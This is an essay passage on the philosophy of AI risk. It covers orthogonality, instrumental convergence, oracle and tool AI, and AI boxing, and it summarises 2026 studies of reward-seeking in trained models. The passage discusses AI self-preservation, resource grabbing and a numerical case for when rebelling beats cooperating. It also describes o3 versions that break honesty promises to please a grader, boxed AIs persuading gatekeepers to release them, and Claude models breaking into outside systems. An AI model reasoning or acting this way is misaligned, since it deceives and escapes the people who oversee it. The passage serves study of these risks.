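Chalmers leaned towards the Humean view that a very intelligent machine could have any values, but he left the question open. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, went further and defended two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that an agent could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. Yudkowsky and Chalmers had both relied on something like the second claim without properly arguing for it.

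### From Thessaloniki to *Minds and Machines*

The paper came out of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, held at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki on 3 and 4 October 2011. Its organiser, Vincent Müller, taught philosophy at the college and also held a fellowship at Oxford. There were 52 speakers, and most of the discussion was about the nature of cognition, such as the body's role in thinking. In *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence, 3–4 October*, a report for a philosophy newsletter, Müller (2011) also noticed "a move towards respectability" for discussion of the singularity. He listed Bostrom, Anders Sandberg, Roman Yampolskiy and Hubert Dreyfus among the participants. Dreyfus was a famous critic of AI, so the move Müller noticed was towards treating the singularity as a respectable subject for debate, which did not require general acceptance of the idea.

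Müller edited a special issue of *Minds and Machines* from the invited papers, and the other papers went into a companion book. The issue's contents page (Müller 2012, in *Theory and Philosophy of AI*) lists five papers, with Bostrom's first. Three of the others are about human cognition, conscious robots and the nature of computation. In his introduction, Müller called the idea of machines surpassing human intelligence "now acceptable".

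Müller had invited the paper, but it also went to referees. Bostrom thanks three anonymous referees, several colleagues, and Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute. The two theses contain many more qualifications than Yudkowsky's chapter, but there is no record of whether the referees asked for them.

Dreyfus's paper, "A History of First Step Fallacies", directly follows Bostrom's. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had used the name for the mistake of treating an early success in AI as the first step towards complete success. Dreyfus compared this to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky by climbing further. He saw no reason to believe anyone was making progress towards AI, and he thought people who looked forward to the singularity were hoping for a technological version of eternal life.

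None of this counts against Bostrom's theses, which are about what intelligent machines would do if people built them. Dreyfus questioned whether the subject was worth studying. His warning about early successes is reasonable, but his claim that there was no progress looks wrong now that AI models complete software tasks that take skilled people more than a day.

### Almost any goal with almost any intelligence

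Bostrom began with Yudkowsky's warning against picturing AI as human-like. He added that an AI could be stranger than an alien, because evolution would probably have given an alien some interest in finding food, avoiding injury or protecting offspring. An AI's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the digits of pi, or make as many paperclips as possible.

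Bostrom stated the orthogonality thesis in terms of a graph. Intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so nearly every point on the graph represents a possible agent. He allowed for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. An agent also has a goal only if the goal is connected to how the agent makes decisions, and this connection may require some intelligence.

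The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible in principle. Bostrom pointed out in a footnote that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy, even for designers who knew how to build the rest of it.

By "intelligence" Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. He illustrated this narrow sense with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom didn't need to decide whether it was, because the man could still be an excellent planner, and so highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

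With this definition, the thesis is close to obvious. Someone who denies it has to hold that great skill at planning inevitably brings certain beliefs with it, perhaps about right and wrong, and that anyone with these beliefs must act on them. Hume's theory of motivation blocks this objection, because Hume held that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom listed three ways in which the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong:

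- Beliefs can motivate by themselves, but an agent can have other desires strong enough to override them.
- Some beliefs do motivate by themselves, but an agent can become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs.
- An agent can be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires, and yet reliably bring about some goal.

Bostrom argued that even if objective moral truths exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them, understanding them might take some faculty other than skill at planning. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) contrasts him with Parfit and Peter Singer, who hoped that moral insight might grow out of the capacity for instrumental reasoning. Bostrom could still be right if some machines gained moral insight this way, but a developer who relied on it would need all of them to do so.

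### Armstrong's longer defence

Bostrom gave the orthogonality thesis only a few pages. His colleague Stuart Armstrong defended it at greater length in *General Purpose Intelligence*, published in the journal *Analysis and Metaphysics* in 2013. Armstrong conceded that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals, such as wanting to be much less efficient, refer to the agent's own intelligence. He set aside such goals, along with any too complicated for an agent to use, and argued that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

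Armstrong separated two ways of denying this. Under "incompleteness", there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence built by people could have. Under "convergence", all such machines would end up with one of a few goals, for instance because they would all discover the same morality. Convergence would have to occur even if the designers knew about it and tried everything to prevent it. Immoral designers would program the machine to ignore morality, and every such attempt would have to fail. Armstrong thought this very unlikely, but admitted that his argument was weaker against incompleteness.

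One of his arguments uses an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. If people could build a superintelligent oracle that accurately predicted the results of actions, they could connect it to a human-level AI with any goal. That AI would ask the oracle what each available action would lead to, then choose the action that best served its goal. Together the two would amount to a superintelligence with that goal, so anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must also deny that people could build such an oracle.

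This argument works well against someone who expects intelligence alone to make a machine moral, but less well against someone who thinks any superintelligence would have values of its own, because that person already doubts that a superintelligence would answer questions for whoever asks.

Armstrong also argued from the range of human goals. Saints, serial killers and instinctive accountants have all existed, so if people can build human-level AI, they can presumably give it any goal that some human has had. Designers could then extend the range with threats. A person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task, without becoming more or less intelligent. A designer could build a similar threat into an AI by adding a simple program that measures progress towards some goal and threatens to erase the rest of the AI if there is none.

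The orthogonality thesis is about what kinds of AI people could build if they tried. It includes no estimate of how often ordinary methods of building AI would produce bad goals. Armstrong wrote that for AI designers the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

### Omohundro's chess robot

Bostrom credited the idea of instrumental convergence to Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher. Omohundro (2007) posted *The Basic AI Drives* on his website shortly before it appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence. He wanted to refute the idea that an AI with a harmless goal would be harmless. He used the example of a chess-playing robot in a ten-minute talk in Memphis in March 2008, which he later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009).

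The robot would look for ways to improve its own software, because each improvement would help it play better for the rest of its existence. It would protect its goals, because a change that damaged them would make it act against its present goals for just as long. It would resist being switched off, because it couldn't play chess if it were off. It would also try to get more matter, energy and computing time to help it with chess, without caring whom it hurt. Omohundro thought that it would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He also thought it hopeless to forbid self-improvement, because an intelligent machine would treat the ban as another problem to solve. It might, for example, build a second machine to make the changes.

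Omohundro also expected such systems to become more rational in the economist's sense, with preferences that an outsider could not exploit. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis has circular preferences. Starting in Memphis, they will pay to travel to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis. Markets and natural selection create pressure to fix only the weaknesses that some rival is already exploiting, but Omohundro argued that a machine able to inspect its own code would look for every possible weakness and remove it, unless doing so took too many resources.

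Bostrom kept Omohundro's basic idea but disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He noted that filing a tax return is useful for almost any goal a person has, but nobody has a drive to do it. Omohundro had made his claims about almost every sufficiently powerful AI, while Bostrom limited his to "many intelligent agents". Bostrom also doubted that agents would generally try to remove every inconsistency. An agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having beliefs that a bookmaker could exploit, and correcting them takes effort.

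The orthogonality thesis was a more important addition. Omohundro only said that he did not care what a system's goal was. Bostrom gave reasons why the goal could be almost anything, so knowing that a machine is intelligent is not enough to predict its final goal. He then used instrumental convergence to show that people might still predict some of its behaviour.

### Survival, fixed goals and intelligence

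In his convergence thesis, Bostrom argued that some means would improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five such means.

The first is self-preservation. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't fear death or value its own life. The argument doesn't apply to an agent whose goal concerns only the present. Software that can copy itself may also have little reason to care about losing one copy if another will carry on with the same goal.

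For such software, keeping its final goals may matter more than survival. The reasoning is the same as in Yudkowsky's example of refusing a pill that would make him enjoy murder. Bostrom listed four kinds of exception:

- An agent may need others to trust it. By adopting a final goal of keeping its promises, and letting others verify this, it could make deals that would otherwise be impossible.
- Others may care what its goals are, and it may change them to please or frustrate those others.
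- It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
- Part of its goal may take up a lot of memory and be very unlikely to affect any decision, so the agent deletes that part.

Omohundro had already mentioned versions of most of these. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström later gave an example of how others could make an agent change its goal. A more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor can find. If it obeys, the captor will preserve 10¹⁷ paperclips in a heap as big as Kebnekaise, a Swedish mountain. The maximiser works out that obeying would leave more paperclips, so it stops valuing them.

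Cases like this also limit the orthogonality thesis. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish a strong version from a weak one. In the strong version, nearly every pairing of intelligence and final goal is possible in any environment, while in the weak version each pairing is possible in some environment. The captured maximiser is a counterexample to the strong version, since an intelligent agent in its position doesn't keep its goal. It doesn't refute the weak version, which is enough to show that a superintelligence could have making paperclips as its final goal.

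Bostrom's third means is cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning usually leads to better decisions. An agent may still prefer to stay as it is if improvement takes too many resources, if it has reliable advisers, or if it values being ignorant of something. Bostrom gave the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its own brain. He expected intelligence to be most valuable to an agent with very large ambitions and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, because such an agent might then be able to shape the whole future.

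### Technology, resources and 32 paperclips

Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials. Bostrom adds that a technology is better or worse only for particular agents in particular circumstances. Mechanical looms made cloth cheaper, but the handloom weavers who opposed them may have been right about their own interests. Even a superintelligence with no rivals might decline to develop a technology that it had no use for, that would take too many resources to develop, or that would help rebels if its rule became unstable.

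Of these means, acquiring resources most directly threatens people. Bostrom considered the objection that people often accumulate wealth for status, so a machine without rivals would seek only a modest amount. He answered that a machine with mature technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including more computers, backup copies and defences. Expansion would also take little effort, because one successful self-copying space probe could begin the settlement of much of the observable universe. It would therefore be worthwhile even if the extra resources were of little use.

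He argued in a footnote that this would remain true of an agent that cares less about the distant future. Suppose it values everything half as much for each century of delay, and that a probe uses one unit of resources and brings back 100. If the launch is ten centuries away, the agent values both the unit used and the 100 gained at 1/1,024 as much, so the launch is still worthwhile. This works if the resources arrive soon after the launch. If the journey itself takes ten centuries, the 100 units are worth only about a tenth of a unit at the time of launch, less than the unit used. Bostrom allowed for such a delay as "a constant factor", but for an agent this impatient the factor is large enough that it would never send the probe.

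In a footnote, Bostrom argues that even an AI with a small goal could keep acquiring resources. This addresses a weakness in Yudkowsky's remark about atoms, since a machine with a small goal might seem safe. Suppose that an AI has the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly and that every clip meets the specification, so it keeps checking. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it will go on forever and acquire more resources for further checks.

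Suppose the AI is 99.9 per cent sure of success after making the clips, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check raises its chance of success by 0.0009 and the second by 0.00009. No number of checks can add more than 0.001 in total. An agent that maximises only its chance of success will still use a planet's worth of resources to gain a tiny part of that 0.001.

| Check | Gain in the chance of success | Worthwhile if checking is free? | Worthwhile if each check costs 0.000001? |
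|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0009 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.00009 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.000009 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0000009 | Yes | No |

If each check carries a penalty of one millionth of the value of success, the machine stops after three checks. Bostrom's example therefore depends on his condition that there is "no relevant cost". It also assumes an agent that always takes the best available action. An agent that stops once it is 99.9 per cent sure wouldn't check at all. A small goal therefore isn't enough to make a machine safe, but it might be if combined with a penalty for further effort. Designers would then have to measure effort correctly, because the machine could otherwise look for resources that the measure left out.

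Bostrom listed other cases in which an agent might not seek more resources. An agent that lacks efficient ways of gathering or using them may find expansion a waste of effort. Rivals may already have taken everything within reach. An agent that suspects it has powerful competitors, or that it lives in a simulation, must consider how the competitors or simulators would react, and Bostrom admitted that nobody fully understood how this would change its behaviour.

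### From useful means to danger

Bostrom concluded that an AI with the goal of calculating digits of pi would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats to itself. People are made of matter it could use, and they might also threaten it. He accepted that such an AI might cooperate with people while this helped it calculate more digits, but wrote that its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" if it came to expect that destroying humanity would let it calculate more.

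Something can be useful to have but unwise to try to get. A bank's money would help most people, but very few of them would do well to rob the bank. Suppose an AI has a 90 per cent chance of reaching its goal by working with people and a 99 per cent chance if it controls everything, and that people will shut it down if it tries to take control and fails. If the attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success, rebelling gives the AI a 49.5 per cent chance of reaching its goal (half of 99), so it does much better by cooperating. Rebelling is better only if the attempt is more than about 91 per cent likely to succeed.

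The convergence thesis therefore doesn't imply that every AI will take whatever it can. But the same figures support Bostrom's warning about relying on an AI's good behaviour. As the AI becomes more capable, its chance of taking control may rise from 50 per cent to 95 per cent, even though its goal hasn't changed. People would have had no warning of this from its long record of cooperation.

The danger also depends on the machine having a goal that leaves out human welfare. The orthogonality thesis establishes only that such goals are possible, and kind machines are possible too. Bostrom needed a reason to expect such goals, but he gave little more than the remark that a machine whose only goal is to calculate pi would "probably" be easier to build than one that values human welfare. That was plausible if programmers write a goal directly into a machine, but nobody knows how to give a model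 trained on human writing that single goal. The paper does not address what goals this kind of training produces, which is now the relevant question.

### Müller and Cannon's objection

Nine years after he published Bostrom's paper, Müller challenged the argument that others had built on it. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduced the standard case to two premises:

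1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

From these two premises, defenders of the argument conclude that superintelligent AI threatens human existence. Müller and Cannon accepted each premise on a suitable reading of "intelligence", but argued that the two readings differ. In the first premise, the word means general intelligence, like that of humans but much greater, while in the second it means only instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the argument is invalid.

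Müller and Cannon then tried to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If it means general intelligence, the second premise looks doubtful. People with general intelligence can reflect on their goals and sometimes give them up, so a machine that far exceeds people at everything should also be able to. If it means instrumental intelligence, the first premise looks doubtful. A program such as AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human but has no knowledge of anything outside the game. To become dangerous, it would have to realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon found it arbitrary to suppose that a machine could think of that but could not think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than Go.

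Häggström replied that such a machine could have all these thoughts and still not act on them. A paperclip maximiser might consider whether to protect ecosystems instead, but its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips, and by that standard its present goal usually wins. It could also consider whether killing everyone is bad. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer paperclips", a clever machine will see that the claim may be false, since greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe false things.

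Müller and Cannon's own example supports Häggström. They compared instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who follows orders, and general intelligence to a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. The general thinks more broadly than the soldier, but she judges each battle by how it serves the war and does not question the war itself. A machine could likewise reconsider everything except its final goal, so the line between the two kinds of thought is less arbitrary than they suggest.

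Häggström saw that his own reply assumed part of what the two sides disagree about, namely that a superintelligence can have a fixed final goal that settles every other question. The assumption would fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: there is an objective morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and any agent that discovers it must act on it. Häggström called this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubted it but could not rule it out, so he concluded that it lowers the risk without removing it. Even a perfectly moral machine might not be safe for people, as Chalmers had noted. If the true morality is to maximise pleasure, the machine might convert human bodies into something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

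He also described a possibility between the two extremes, which Armstrong had suggested to him. Superintelligent machines that revise their goals might settle on one of several stable sets, depending on where they started. Designers would then have less freedom than Bostrom supposed, but they would still have to choose a good starting point.

Müller and Cannon were right that writers on AI risk use "intelligence" in two ways, and that anyone arguing for the risk has to explain why great general ability would not change a machine's goals. But they did not show that reflection would improve those goals. They also conceded that a highly capable machine with merely instrumental intelligence could do great damage, perhaps cause a catastrophe, which is much of what people who worry about AI fear.

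### What training rewards

Bostrom and Häggström both reasoned about agents with a definite final goal. Developers can't write such a goal into current models. They use reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model may learn to do the task its developers intended or to do whatever the grader will reward, and the two look the same whenever the grader rewards the right behaviour.

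Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run for capability only, with no safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the models could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

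| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Late in training | 87 per cent | 9 per cent |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Further training had made the model more honest in some cases and less honest in others, depending on what it believed the grader wanted. The pattern was similar on 14 coding tests, where the documents described harmless preferences such as double quotation marks. The late versions increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

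In this run, o3's honesty came to depend on what it predicted would earn a reward. That is poor support for the hope that more capable machines will also be more moral, though o3 is far from a superintelligence and OpenAI had deliberately left out the safety training.

The result may not hold for other models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The replication was one person's course project and used a different model and training run, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always has this effect.

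The variety of the training may explain the difference. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to study when training favours reasoning about reward over habits that merely happen to earn it. Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one earns rewards only on that task, but working out what the grader wants may help with all 100. That strategy can therefore win even if it is much rarer at the start, and in the mathematical model, enough variety makes up for almost any initial rarity. This resembles instrumental convergence, except that Bostrom expected an agent to choose a widely useful means because it understood its own situation, whereas here the training process makes a widely useful strategy more common whether or not the model planned it.

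Researchers have begun to measure these pressures directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method for calculating how much each pressure in training contributes to the spread of a trait. The researchers hope to use it to test arguments about misaligned behaviour that have so far been mostly verbal, and they have checked it on several training set-ups.

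A related approach borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is equals the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average success. Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering, and training gives flattering answers a weight of 1.2 and the others 0.8. The covariance is 0.1 and the average weight is 1, so the flattering share rises from 50 to 60 per cent. This can happen even if the grader does not reward flattery, as long as the flattering answers were more often correct. A developer can therefore reward the right thing and still change the model in unintended ways. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the equation to track traits that spread during training although the reward does not target them.

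None of this work establishes that current models have final goals in Bostrom's sense. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by its effect on behaviour, and their definition deliberately covers both models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that seek approval so that training will leave some different goal unchanged. Bostrom's argument about keeping one's goals would predict the second behaviour. Both kinds of model would break the promise when they believed the grader wanted them to, so the experiment can't distinguish them.

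## Whether a confined, question-answering AI would be safe

Even if nobody can be sure what goals a machine has, its owners might still limit what it can do. They could keep it cut off from the outside world, which is called confinement or "AI boxing", or they could build an oracle AI, which only answers questions. Bostrom argued that machines with very different goals would all have reason to acquire resources. Both ideas look attractive in light of that argument, because a machine can't take resources it can't reach.

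### Two conversations in 2002

The dispute came to the journals from a 2002 web page by Yudkowsky, which opens with an imaginary conversation. One person suggests sealing an AI in hardware that communicates only with its programmers until they are convinced it is safe. The other replies that a mind far better than a human one would persuade them to let it out. The first person can't imagine how, because a programmer can always say no.

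Yudkowsky tested whether a confined AI could persuade a person to release it by playing the AI himself in private text chats that lasted at least two hours. Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. Yudkowsky agreed to pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept him in, but both let him out. He then wrote rules for future tests. The person playing the AI may not offer the gatekeeper anything in the real world, the gatekeeper must keep talking, any release must be voluntary, and neither may reveal what they said. The secrecy was meant to stop sceptics from reading the winning argument and deciding that it would not have worked on them.

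It also stops anyone from checking whether they are right. The two results are evidence against the view that release is unimaginable, because if one human can talk another into it, a much more intelligent machine presumably could too. But they are a poor guide to how a trained guard would behave. Yudkowsky accepted only opponents who already believed in confinement, they had very little money at stake, and his rules let the person playing the AI decide the result of any test the gatekeeper ran. One reader, Hal Finney, suggested letting third parties question the gatekeeper in public beforehand to show how firm the gatekeeper was.

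Yudkowsky wrote that although he sometimes used the word "experiment", the results were "strictly anecdotal evidence". Chalmers still cited the page in 2010 for "some experiments", and the Oxford paper on oracle AI also lists it as a reference. Referees for the two journals could not have examined the conversations.

### The leakproof ideal

At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Chalmers was optimistic about confinement. According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog post by someone who heard the talk, he favoured creating AI through simulated evolution inside a virtual world that people would create and monitor. He presented this as both the most plausible route to superintelligence and the safest. His ideal was a "leakproof singularity", in which nothing gets out of the virtual world and no information from outside gets in.

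In the article a year later he kept the name but wrote that a perfectly leakproof singularity is "impossible, or at least pointless". For an AI to be of any use or interest, he argued, people must at least observe it, and whatever they observe affects them. They also decide whether to give it more access to the world, so what they observe may affect that decision.

Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to leave a virtual world almost certainly would. He had more hope for the first machines at or slightly above human level. He thought confinement might give people time to study them, and that it was almost certainly safer than starting with robots. People could then remove the barriers in stages if the machines turned out well, or keep them isolated and slow them down if they turned out badly. Chalmers thought, however, that switching off conscious machines would be a form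 of genocide.

A virtual world would also limit an intelligence explosion, because everything in it has to share the computer that runs it. Simulating a whole physical world would take enormous computing power. Designers could save most of that power by giving the world simple physics and running the minds as separate programs, but the inhabitants would then find no brains in their heads. Chalmers expected them to conclude, like Descartes, that the mind is separate from the body. They would also find it hard to improve minds they couldn't locate. He thought such limits might be welcome at first.

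He said little about an AI that answers questions and has no goals of its own. He thought it might pose fewer risks in responsible hands and be a useful first step, but that the arrangement would be unstable because someone would eventually build machines with the full range of human abilities.

Francis Heylighen held that a mind depends on its body and environment, which implies that a leakproof AI might never become intelligent enough to need confining. Awret reports that Heylighen doubted anyone could simulate senses that had evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Heylighen also suggested that a lack of values might slow an intelligence explosion until it levelled off. Chalmers called this intriguing, but replied that Heylighen's only reason for expecting an AI to lack values was that values need a rich environment, which an AI could have.

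That reply is harder to combine with confinement than Chalmers acknowledged. The more an AI's surroundings resemble the human world, the more it can learn about people, and a leakproof world is supposed to keep that information out. Today's language models became very capable largely by learning from text, which suggests that Heylighen was too pessimistic about minds without bodies. But people wrote that text, so developers gave up half of the leakproof ideal from the start, the half that keeps information about people from reaching the AI.

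### Whether to release a machine that seems benign

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wrote the one commentary devoted to confinement. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2012) set out to define the problem formally, reviewed existing solutions and their shortcomings, and proposed a more secure protocol. He claimed only that the protocol "might delay" the harmful effects of a singularity while people benefited from the machine. He also connected the subject to the "confinement problem" that computer scientists had worked on since 1973, when Butler Lampson described the difficulty of stopping a program from passing on information it handles.

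Chalmers praised Yampolskiy's commentary but disagreed with one of its conclusions, that people should never release a confined AI, even if they had reason to believe it was benign. He answered that somebody will probably build an unconfined AI+ sooner or later, and that it would be better for the first one to be benign.

His answer depends on whether the first unconfined machine could prevent later ones from causing disaster. Suppose a team is 95 per cent sure that its machine is benign, and another developer is certain to release one that has an even chance of being disastrous. If a benign machine could prevent that disaster, releasing it lowers the risk from 50 per cent to 5. If it could not, releasing it raises the risk slightly, to 52.5 per cent (5 per cent, plus half of the remaining 95). Chalmers's argument therefore works only if the machine is powerful enough to protect people from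 its successors, like the one in Yudkowsky's plan of 2008. A team would have to be very sure of its judgement before releasing such a machine.

The numbers also support Yampolskiy's position if the chance of a rival release is below 10 per cent. Keeping the machine confined is then safer even if it could have protected everyone. Neither author estimated that chance, though Chalmers's phrase "probably inevitable" implies that it is high.

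### The paper on oracle AI

*Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, all at Oxford, is the longest journal treatment of the subject from these years. *Minds and Machines* accepted it on 24 May 2012, and Oxford's repository records it as peer reviewed. The journal also published Bostrom's paper on the goals of superintelligent machines. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thank Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson, and the Singularity Institute's Carl Shulman and Anna Salamon for their help.

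*Thinking inside the box* (2012) considers oracles, AIs that only answer questions, because making a superintelligence safe in general had proved "considerably harder than expected". The paper examines ways of controlling an oracle and finds that physical barriers are worth having but not enough, and that the other methods are either inadequate or dangerous in themselves. Its abstract concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but "still remains potentially dangerous".

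Chalmers's dilemma still applies to an oracle, because its answers affect people, and such effects make confinement imperfect. People consult an oracle in order to act on its answers, so its inability to act directly is a weaker safeguard than it seems, especially if they can't judge the advice for themselves.

Armstrong and his co-authors still thought oracles deserved research. They called the problems of accuracy and containment "strictly simpler" than the general problem of AI safety. This is plausible, since people who could make an unrestricted AI safe could presumably have it answer questions, while a safe oracle might not be safe without its restrictions, but the simpler problems could still be too hard to solve. They hoped for quick progress because so few people had studied these methods, and ended by suggesting that superhuman AI might be "potentially survivable". Confinement was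 still failing in 2026, when Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests.

### Karnofsky's tool

The most pointed objection to the Oxford paper came from Holden Karnofsky, who co-directed GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on the website LessWrong, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend it, partly because the institute assumed a powerful AI would be an agent, a system that acts to maximise something. He complained that Armstrong and his co-authors made the same assumption and treated an oracle as an "agent trapped in a box".

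Karnofsky wanted developers to build tools instead, and his example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. In his account, an agent and a tool both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool explains it to the user, along with its likely results and the alternatives. A tool can misunderstand a question, but it isn't trying to bring anything about, so it has no reason to deceive anyone and doesn't need confining.

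Some people objected that powerful AI would have to improve itself and so become an agent. He answered that a tool could go through a fixed number of improvements and still be a tool. Others said that it would need to act in order to gather data. He replied that it could recommend what data to collect and leave the decision to people. He thought a tool could even help its users work out how to build a Friendly AI. Without such help, he was very pessimistic. Even if the institute built what it believed to be a Friendly AI, and a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the reasoning, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent.

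Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft and conceded that the institute had no clear written answer to the point about tools. Yudkowsky then wrote a long reply, also on LessWrong. He thought Karnofsky's proposal sounded simple only because it was in English, and that the difficulty lay in the step where the tool explains its result.

Users of a question-answering tool may be unable to understand or check its answers. A chess program's full explanation of why a move is best is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence that will produce a protein to cure cancer, its users may have no way to confirm that it will work. Designers would therefore want a tool that makes people understand, and they would have to specify what counts as a good explanation. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader to show how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest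 way to be rid of a disease, and the tool reports that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate. If designers instead reward the tool for good outcomes rather than accuracy, it may make false statements when they lead to better outcomes than true ones.

He also doubted that a tool could simply score every option. Mathematicians took about thirty years to prove that twenty moves are always enough to solve a Rubik's Cube, and they had to invent new methods and write programs to do it. A tool that solved harder problems would have to do similar original research, and its answers would depend on how it searched as well as on what it was asked to find. He denied that software is naturally limited to giving advice, since cars adjust their own stability and trading programs place their own orders. He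 concluded that building a safe tool would require much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

Yudkowsky was right that a tool that words its explanations for their effect on the reader is already trying to bring something about. Google Maps can use a fixed display because anyone can read a map. His objection is weaker where people can check an answer without understanding how the machine found it, as they can with a mathematical proof that a simple program verifies line by line. He also showed only that a tool would have dangers of its own, not that it would be as dangerous as an agent. Karnofsky was right about the narrower complaint, because the institute had relied on an assumption it had not defended in print.

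Companies have since made the line between tools and agents easier to cross than Karnofsky hoped. The same language model can suggest a command to a user or, with a little extra software, run it. The two steps are separable, as he said, but that also makes the second as easy to add as to leave out.

### Developers who do not confine

Some people told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would ignore theories of Friendly AI too, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That is a fair criticism of the institute's plan, but tool AI has the same weakness, because it protects people only from developers who choose it.

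A writer on AI risk later objected in an online discussion that, in their academic papers, Chalmers, Yampolskiy and the three Oxford authors had asked only whether confinement was feasible, which left the impression that successful confinement would be enough. Confining one oracle well does not stop a second developer from connecting a similar machine to the internet. He thought this a far better argument against relying on oracles than the usual claim that nobody can confine a superior mind, which tends to start quarrels about Yudkowsky's two conversations.

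The complaint is a little unfair to Chalmers. He warned in 2010 that competition might lead developers to ignore such constraints, and he cited the likelihood of an unconfined machine in arguing against Yampolskiy. But he set the practical questions aside in the article and gave them only two sentences in the reply.

Another participant answered that serious oracle researchers had always known this. He said they assumed the world would not survive long once several organisations had oracles, and were really asking whether a group that had the only one for six months could use it to save the world. He said that nobody could have put this in a serious academic journal in the 2010s, and that researchers were reluctant to say it publicly because it sounded like a request to let them run the universe. He offered no documents and admitted that the claim was hard to check. If he was right, the journals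 printed the technical half of the argument, and readers outside a small circle had no chance to object to the plan behind it.

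## Conference proceedings, an edited collection and other journals

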